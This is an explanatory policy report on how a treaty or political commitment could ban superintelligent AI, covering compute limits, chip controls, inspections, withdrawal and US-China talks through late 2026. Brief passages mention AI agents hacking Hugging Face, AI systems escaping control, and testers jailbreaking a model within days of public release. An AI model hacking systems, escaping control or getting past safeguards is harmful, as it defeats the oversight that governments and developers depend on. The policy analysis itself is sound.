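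Checking inference is harder than checking training, and it has become more urgent. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence through use alone. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that public models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks, which resemble much of the work in AI research. Lim and Kok describe 700 OpenAI agents, programs that act on their own, hacking the AI platform Hugging Face in July. To tell forbidden research from a company's ordinary programming, inspectors would need to know what a model was working on as well as how much computing it used.

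For undeclared sites, the draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. In the version with a two-member Executive Council, both members must approve each inspection, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each would then have to rely mostly on its own spies and satellites to monitor the other. In the version with fifteen members, a majority could order an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not let an accused state refuse an inspection, and under the Iran deal five of the eight participants could settle an access dispute.

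### How better methods erode a limit

Even a perfect count of chips would not hold AI at its present level, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer calculations (FLOP). Scher and colleagues use a historical trend from earlier research, in which the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. The table applies that rate to a training run at the draft's upper limit and to the largest cluster anyone could own without declaring it.

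| Years after the limit takes effect | FLOP needed to match a 10²⁴ run from the first year | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

After a little over four years, a training run small enough to need no approval could match the largest run the ban originally allowed. The draft's numbers are based on the methods of mid-2025. If the trend has continued since August 2025, a run at the limit in December 2026 would achieve as much as more than four of the earlier ones, and the limit would have to fall to about 2.3 × 10²³ calculations to stay as strict. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. A council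 could lower the limit a little every year, but it could not plan for another jump like that.

This is why the draft bans research as well as training. Article VIII restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers faster chips, better ways of manufacturing them, and methods for spreading one training run over many small sites. Each country would have to stop its residents from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea, but see no alternative, because a limit on computing alone would still let AI advance through research. Research on specific uses such as drug discovery would remain legal.

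They propose to check compliance with the research ban mainly by monitoring people. They estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Governments could interview these people, keep track of where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. It would be a warning sign if many people suddenly left universities and companies for unnamed employers.

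This check is easy to overrate, though. Soviet officials hid their biological weapons programme for years despite its huge staff. An AI project could need far fewer people, especially now that AI agents can do some of the work, which would leave fewer former staff to interview. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might pursue a different approach to AI unnoticed.

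A secret research group and a hidden cluster would also strengthen each other. After three years of progress at the usual rate, the 1,000-chip cluster described above could do work that would take 27,000 chips with today's methods. If governments stopped most open research, progress would presumably slow, though nobody knows by how much, because a secret group could not draw on the published work of thousands of others.

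### States that stay out and states that leave

Only members could own large clusters or buy AI chips. Exports to non-members would face a presumption of refusal, as missile exports do in the Missile Technology Control Regime, though non-members could still rent monitored chips over the internet. The draft predicts that these restrictions, together with pressure from Washington and Beijing, would bring in nearly every state. The old complaint of discrimination has already resurfaced. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

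If sanctions and diplomacy failed, Article XII would allow "Protective Actions" against anyone credibly suspected of building superintelligence, whether or not their country had joined. These could include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The acting state would have to explain itself publicly and stop once the threat was gone, and the other members would promise not to treat its actions as aggression.

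That promise could not bind an attacked state that had never joined, because a treaty creates no obligations for outsiders without their consent. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but many governments reject the idea that this right covers an attack on a project that might become dangerous years later. Force would also be close to useless against the two leading countries, since both have nuclear weapons. Any attack would have to come before the model was finished, because bombs can destroy chips, but a finished model is a set of files that somebody can copy and take elsewhere.

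A member could leave on 12 months' notice, under the same supreme-interests clause as in the 1963 test ban. The draft goes further than any arms treaty its authors could find, because the departing state would have to give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment during those 12 months, and would remain open to Protective Actions afterwards. A government leaving in order to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

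Some stronger devices have been suggested but left out of the text. The United States and China could each hold a switch that would permanently disable the other's clusters, or chips could stop working unless several governments regularly renewed the chips' licences. These devices would work without the help of a state that left the agreement, but both governments would have to trust that nobody would use them in an unrelated dispute.

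### What exists in December 2026

No intergovernmental agreement or company pledge now in force prohibits the development of superintelligent AI. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their own proposal does not exist. The United States and China have only a short series of statements and an agreement to talk.

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks of September 2026, describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments.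 It also reports that the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After their September summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and the two governments agreed to adopt the term, so the dialogue is not about banning AI that surpasses humans. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Earlier lines of communication have not always worked. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese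 counterparts in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

On the day of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always remain under human control. They still differed when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Euronews summed up their public positions that day in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Their disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

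The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. If the agreement exists, it is a spoken political commitment about the use of AI, so a government could keep it while building superintelligence.

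Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their ban that begins with joint declarations by the two governments, for example against using AI to attack each other's power grids. The governments would then open secure channels, exchange confidential information about their most capable systems and data centres, and notify each other before large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. By December 2026 the governments had agreed to a channel, but not to exchange that information or give notice of training runs.

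Meetings of more countries have produced broader but vaguer texts. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that advanced AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. They promised to cooperate but accepted no limits. Later summits in Paris and New Delhi focused more on spreading AI's benefits, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement of February 2025. China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026, with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

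### What the companies have promised

The closest thing to a promise not to develop dangerous AI came from companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, signed voluntary commitments. Each agreed to publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies set their own levels and judged their own compliance, and the commitments include no penalty for breaking them.

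Anthropic had gone further in 2023, with a policy of pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that stopping alone would do little good if less careful developers carried on. The Center for AI Safety, an American research group, cited that decision in a November 2026 statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The episode follows the logic of the repeated game, since the pledge put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage as its rivals caught up, and nobody had promised to reciprocate.

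Company leaders have since asked governments to solve the problem. At the Security Council in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building ways for governments to verify one another's commitments. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. This is at least some evidence that a leading company can slow down without collapsing.

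On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, the work of making AI behave as its developers intend. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Smaller-scale research continued, and the delay did not bind competitors. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days.

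## Which form suits which part of a ban on superintelligent AI

A ban on superintelligent AI that lasted years would need governments to agree on several parts: a promise not to develop it, a limit on the computing power used for training, controls on the supply of chips, inspections, a way to warn one another of incidents, restraint on research, and rules for leaving the agreement. These parts do not all need the same legal form.

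The table rates the four forms on each part. Each cell gives ratings for compliance, adaptability and enforcement, in that order, as high (H), medium (M) or low (L). A dash means the form cannot do the job. Nobody has tried any of this for AI, so the ratings are judgements based on how similar arrangements have worked for weapons, trade and the environment.

| Part of the ban | Treaty | Political commitment | Export-control club | Tacit norm | Best fit |
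|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to develop | M, L, M | L, H, L | – | L, L, L | Treaty |
| Compute limit | M, M, M | M, H, L | – | L, L, L | Annex to a treaty |
| Chip supply | M, L, M | M, H, M | H, M, M | L, L, L | Club |
| Inspections | M, M, M | M, H, L | – | – | Treaty, after trial visits |
| Incident notices | M, L, L | M, H, L | L, M, L | L, L, L | Political commitment |
| Restraint on research | M, L, L | L, H, L | L, M, M | M, M, L | National laws and a norm among scientists |
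| Exit | M, L, M | L, H, L | L, H, L | – | Treaty |

### The promise and the limit

A promise not to develop superintelligent AI has to outlast the leaders who make it. It contains little technical detail that could go out of date, so the slowness of treaties does little harm and may even help. Export-control clubs do not restrict what their own members develop, and a tacit norm would have no obvious line to form around.

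Legal force might still add little. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) assumes that a great power would face only minor material penalties for breaking such an agreement, and would comply mainly to protect its reputation. If so, a treaty is stronger than a political commitment only to the extent that breaking it does more damage to a state's reputation. Finke adds that reputation is especially valuable if countries with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain. A government that expected its AI to replace foreign suppliers would care less about its reputation.

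MIRI's drafts differ in how they word the promise not to develop superintelligence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a version in which each party to a treaty "shall not" develop it, while in the version by Scher and colleagues, each party to an agreement "does not" develop it. Drafters often avoid "shall" when they want a text to be nonbinding, but the Scher version uses the word in later articles and has a withdrawal clause like those in arms control treaties. Governments that signed it as written would probably be making a treaty.

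The compute limit needs a number, and even advocates of strict limits disagree widely about what it should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of them would ban training runs above a threshold, and the thresholds vary a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Negotiators are unlikely to get the number right the first time, so it belongs in an annex that they can change without ratification. The number could also rest on a political commitment, as the unratified SALT II limits did for years, but any government could then drop it overnight.

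### Chips and inspections

Chip supply suits a club because only a few companies make the essential parts. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) estimates that about three factories make all the main processors. The governments that host these companies could act without waiting for the rest of the world, and refusing a licence both applies the rule and punishes a violator. Admitting China would slow agreement, but without China the club would have no control over Chinese factories.

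A club cannot recall chips that companies have already sold. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace most of the others too. That would leave about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. MIRI argues that this stock would shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete. That would help a ban after several years, but not in the first year.

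Chips are much harder to find at sites below a certain size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the sites. If a government did, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

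Electricity records might not reveal such a site either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that some warships already carry reactors big enough to power 100,000 H100s, so a military could generate the electricity itself. Inspectors therefore need to get inside buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking data centres for hidden rooms and asking the suppliers of specialised components for their records. It also warns that developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites.

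Foreign inspectors would mostly visit private companies, and a treaty gives legislatures a strong reason to pass laws requiring those companies to admit them. The United States passed such a law in 1998 for the Chemical Weapons Convention. A political commitment can also give inspectors wide access, as the Iran nuclear deal did. Neither form prevents a host government from later shutting inspectors out, and both Iran and Russia have done so.

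### Notices and research

Governments usually benefit from warning each other that an AI system has escaped control or that an attack was an accident, so a political commitment is enough to arrange these warnings. It also lets them change the definition of an incident as they learn. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel at a summit where they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to KSL's *China and US agree to establish AI safety channel*. Whatever form the agreement takes, a government that caused an embarrassing incident would have a reason to keep quiet, and the others might never find out.

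Restraint on research is the hardest part of a ban to check, and Scher calls it one of the weak points of MIRI's plan. But national law can restrict research more than people tend to assume. Under American export rules, telling a foreigner about a controlled technology counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to publish or even use their own inventions.

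Payment can work alongside punishment. In 1994 the United States and other governments set up a centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. MIRI wants to fund jobs for AI researchers in a similar way, which would also make them more expensive for a government outside the ban to hire. A norm among scientists would help restrain those who want to publish. These measures would not reach a secret government laboratory, so the research rules can slow a violator but would rarely catch one.

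### A binding core with adjustable limits

Given the ratings, a combination of forms seems best. A short treaty could contain the promise not to build superintelligent AI, the inspectors' right of entry and the rules for leaving. An annex could hold the compute limit and the size at which owners must declare a cluster, and a standing technical body could propose changes to it. The chip-making countries could run a supply club alongside the treaty. Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, suggests that states could deny chips to governments that violate a wider agreement or stay outside it. States could start issuing incident notices at once, as a political commitment.

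The combination depends on how the parties change the annex. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the American and Chinese members of the council must both agree to any change, so either can keep an outdated limit in place. The parties could instead have the limit fall to a third of its previous level every year unless all council members agreed to hold it, so that no single state could block the tightening. But if research slowed more than expected, the limit would reach ordinary commercial work within a few years, and a government that disliked this could only persuade the others or leave.

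Governments can also leave some parts of a ban to later agreements. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer committed its parties mainly to research, and limits on chemicals followed in the Montreal Protocol. Finke thinks AI is developing too fast for this order and would impose limits first, then negotiate the conditions for lifting them.

### How the ban could end

Scher and colleagues' draft has no end date. They suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have solved alignment problems for several years, experts agree that the methods work, governments can control misuse, and there is a cautious AI project under worldwide monitoring. Finke proposes a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions,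 they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

These defaults favour different governments. Under the draft without an end date, a state that wanted to resume development would have to withdraw. Under Finke's proposal, it could refuse every set of conditions and wait for the limit to expire, much as New START expired in 2026 with no successor. Finke concedes that developers who expected a fixed limit to lapse would prepare for larger projects beforehand, and that lobbyists would focus on the renewal date.

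History offers little guidance on conditions for success. Finke examined treaties from the 1922 naval treaty to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and none of them specifies what would show that it was no longer needed. Finke rated seven possible conditions:

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Follows the real risk | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
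| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in preparedness, meaning better safety research and a society better able to cope with AI, tracks the risk most closely, but tests of it can mislead. Finke describes a company's experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. Once anyone could try, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Counting incidents is simpler, but someone who wanted to prolong the ban could cause a few. A period without incidents would also provide little information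 about AI systems that the ban had prevented.

A member might want to leave before the danger has passed. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party withdraw over a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties didn't foresee the change and it radically alters what they still have to do. Finke thinks one likely reason for leaving is that a country outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of overtaking the members. Finke would therefore let a member leave on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken. That would give the members time to keep ahead of the outsider.

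Scher and colleagues want 12 months so that the others can watch the departing state give up its chips. Their period is meant to disarm a member that might become the threat, whereas Finke's is meant to help a worried member catch up with an outsider. Finke would have no withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI, and cites the relative success of the naval treaty. That example is weak because Japan secretly broke the treaty for years. A better model may be the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, under which withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war, though no nuclear-armed state has signed it.

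### A secret breach, month by month

Suppose two states, A and B, agree on a compute limit and A secretly builds a cluster of 10,000 H100s. If A matches the fastest construction so far, building the site takes four months. The cluster then needs about four more months to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. Assume, for illustration, that this much compute, combined with secretly improved methods, would give A a decisive lead, and that B needs two months to stop the project by cutting off supplies, sabotage or force. A finishes at the end of month 8, so B has to act by the end of month 6.

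The table shows when B's response would take effect, depending on when it discovers the project and how long it waits before acting.

| B discovers the project in | No wait | Four-month wait | Twelve-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Month 3, in time | Month 7, in time | Month 15, too late |
| Month 3 | Month 5, in time | Month 9, too late | Month 17, too late |
| Month 5 | Month 7, in time | Month 11, too late | Month 19, too late |
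| Month 7 | Month 9, too late | Month 13, too late | Month 21, too late |

If A breaks the ban, B can respond the same day under either a political commitment or a well-drafted treaty. If B can show a material breach, it may suspend the treaty, and the usual three-month wait does not apply in cases of special urgency. B can normally refuse to sell chips to A without suspending the treaty at all. B would have to wait only if it suspected A without proof, and so had to leave through the withdrawal clause, and wanted to do something the treaty forbade, such as resume its own training. A long notice period would then protect A if it was cheating. A political commitment would avoid the wait, but it would also let B abandon the ban over a false alarm.

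Better detection helps whatever the legal form. The next table gives the chance that B stops the project, assuming B has the same chance of discovering it each month.

| Monthly chance of discovery | No wait | Four-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 47 percent | 19 percent |
| 25 percent | 82 percent | 44 percent |
| 50 percent | 98 percent | 75 percent |

Inspections could change the result by turning suspicion into proof. Suppose B spots an unusual building by satellite in month 3. If A has to admit inspectors within a day and they need a month to reach a finding, B can act in month 4. If the two governments first argue about access for four months, B can't act until month 8, which is too late. A binding right of entry would help, unless A could veto the inspection, as it could under the draft with a two-member council. The Iran deal limited such arguments to 24 days even though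 it wasn't legally binding, so the access clause matters more than whether the document is a treaty.

Legal form matters most when a state leaves openly. Suppose A has 100,000 H100s in declared data centres and announces that the ban no longer applies to it. Those chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days, well before the two months B needs to respond. If A gives four months' notice and respects it, B has time to respond. If A must also give up its chips during a 12-month notice period, B has little left to respond to. A political commitment could contain the same clause, but governments seldom write one into such texts. The United States did observe six months' notice when it left its treaties on missile defence and intermediate-range missiles.

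The points above concern a state that has already decided to cheat or leave. A binding treaty might deter a state from doing so in the first place, but in the repeated game above, no plausible penalty for breaking a treaty outweighed a decisive prize. To be deterred, A would have to believe that B would discover the project in time, or that the finished system would also be dangerous to A.

### A treaty backed by force

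MIRI wants a treaty that also restrains countries outside it. It argues that one unsafe superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, and that if only some countries join, the careful ones will slow down while the reckless ones continue. MIRI proposes attracting outsiders by offering them access to members' computing clusters and help with costs. Countries that stayed out would face bans on imports of their AI services, as well as the chip controls and Protective Actions in the draft agreement.

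This plan fits the scenario in one respect, because any response has to come before the project succeeds. MIRI also admits that the threat could backfire. A government that thought it could finish before anyone stopped it might rush, and others that doubted they could stop it might join the race.

MIRI's historical examples are not encouraging. Neither the sanctions on North Korea nor the sabotage in Iran ended the targeted country's nuclear programme.

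The case for a treaty in particular is also incomplete. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* points out that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues at length that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but much less fully that a treaty is the best way to prevent it and that governments must conclude one now. The coercive measures in MIRI's plan would mostly work the same way without a treaty, since a treaty would not bind outsiders and the chip suppliers can refuse sales under their own laws. A treaty would matter more for keeping the United States and China inside the ban, because force is least usable against them.

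### A declaration first

Others would start with a political commitment between the United States and China, because a treaty could take too long. Baker notes that negotiating the IAEA's statute took more than ten years from the first UN discussions. If AI methods kept improving at their historical rate for ten years, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability would fall about 59,000-fold, and chip controls that worked at the start of the talks would be nearly useless by the end.

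Baker thinks a small group of countries could agree faster than the whole world but would lack legitimacy, especially among poorer countries that bear the risks of AI and may see few of its benefits. A promise to open the agreement to all countries could help. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an accord on destroying chemical weapons that included a pledge to work towards a worldwide ban. The accord never took effect, but governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. Negotiators had already been working on the convention for years, so the accord only partly explains the signing.

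The events of autumn 2026 show that governments can make promises quickly without committing to broader cooperation. The September summit produced a promise of talks, which the White House said would begin by November, according to Berkowitz. About a week after the summit, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports, Trump rejected such calls and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies. In November the two leaders reportedly agreed on human control of military AI while Washington was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies, according to Udinmwen.

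A declaration is therefore a sensible place to start, but only for the parts of a ban where a sudden reversal would do little damage. The governments could exchange the locations of large data centres and give notice of training runs, and either could stop if the other did. If they instead began by halting their leading projects based on a spoken promise, the first to restart in secret would gain the most.

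### Whether rivals would stop

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, considers bans and pauses largely futile. He argues that no major power will promise not to develop its AI while its adversaries advance theirs, openly or in secret. Thierer accepts that treaties and sanctions can address some malicious uses of AI. For the rest, he would rely on constant communication, professional norms and other soft law, while the United States keeps up with its adversaries' abilities.

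The Soviet biological weapons programme supports Thierer's objection, since Moscow expanded it after signing a ban. But rivals have also given up weapons they could have kept. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles under the 1987 treaty, and Russia and the United States destroyed the chemical weapons they had declared. In each case inspectors could check compliance, and the weapons were not the ones their owners valued most. Thierer's objection is therefore strongest against an unverifiable ban on something everyone wants.

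The main disagreement is over whether everyone would want superintelligent AI. Scher argues that it differs from nuclear weapons because a system its developers cannot control would destroy them along with everyone else. A government that believes this has no reason to race, but one that expects to control the system has a strong reason to, and Thierer's prediction then holds for both treaties and political commitments. The choice of legal form would do little to change that government's mind, but evidence about whether anyone can control such systems might.

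Thierer also warns that an attempt to remove one danger can create another, including war. This applies to MIRI's plan to disable foreign data centres. The plan's supporters have to show that a war over a data centre is less likely, or less terrible, than the project it would stop.

### Compliance built into machines

Some researchers would rather rely on technical controls than on promises. These could include the shared licences and switches for chips that Scher and colleagues left out of their draft. Finke considers a world with such devices more favourable but assumes, as a precaution, that they will not exist in time. If engineers could secure the chips against the governments that own them, legal form would matter much less, because a state that left the agreement would lose the use of its chips.

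*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building the rules into AI agents instead. Such an agent would follow its government's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. A government could then prove what its agents would refuse to do without revealing everything it used them for, which might make monitoring easier to accept. The article concentrates on agents that states deploy and leaves private ones aside. It also argues that international law should treat such an agent's actions as acts of the state that deployed it.

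Restricting AI agents would suit some parts of a ban better than others. Agents could refuse to help with prohibited research or to hide an incident, and these refusals would matter more as agents did more of the research. But a state that wanted to cheat could run an unrestricted agent or use human researchers. Other governments would need to know that it had not, so they would again have to search for hidden chips.

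Engineers could train an agent to follow a political commitment just as well as a treaty, so long as the wording was precise enough to apply. Disputes over whether a state had broken its commitment would become disputes over how the agent should interpret the text, and the article discusses special tribunals for settling them.

The proposal also requires developers to make very capable agents refuse reliably, even when their owners want them to comply. Testers broke the system in Finke's example within five days of its opening to the public, and a government with full control of its own agent would have much longer. If developers solved this problem, they would remove part of the reason for banning more powerful agents.
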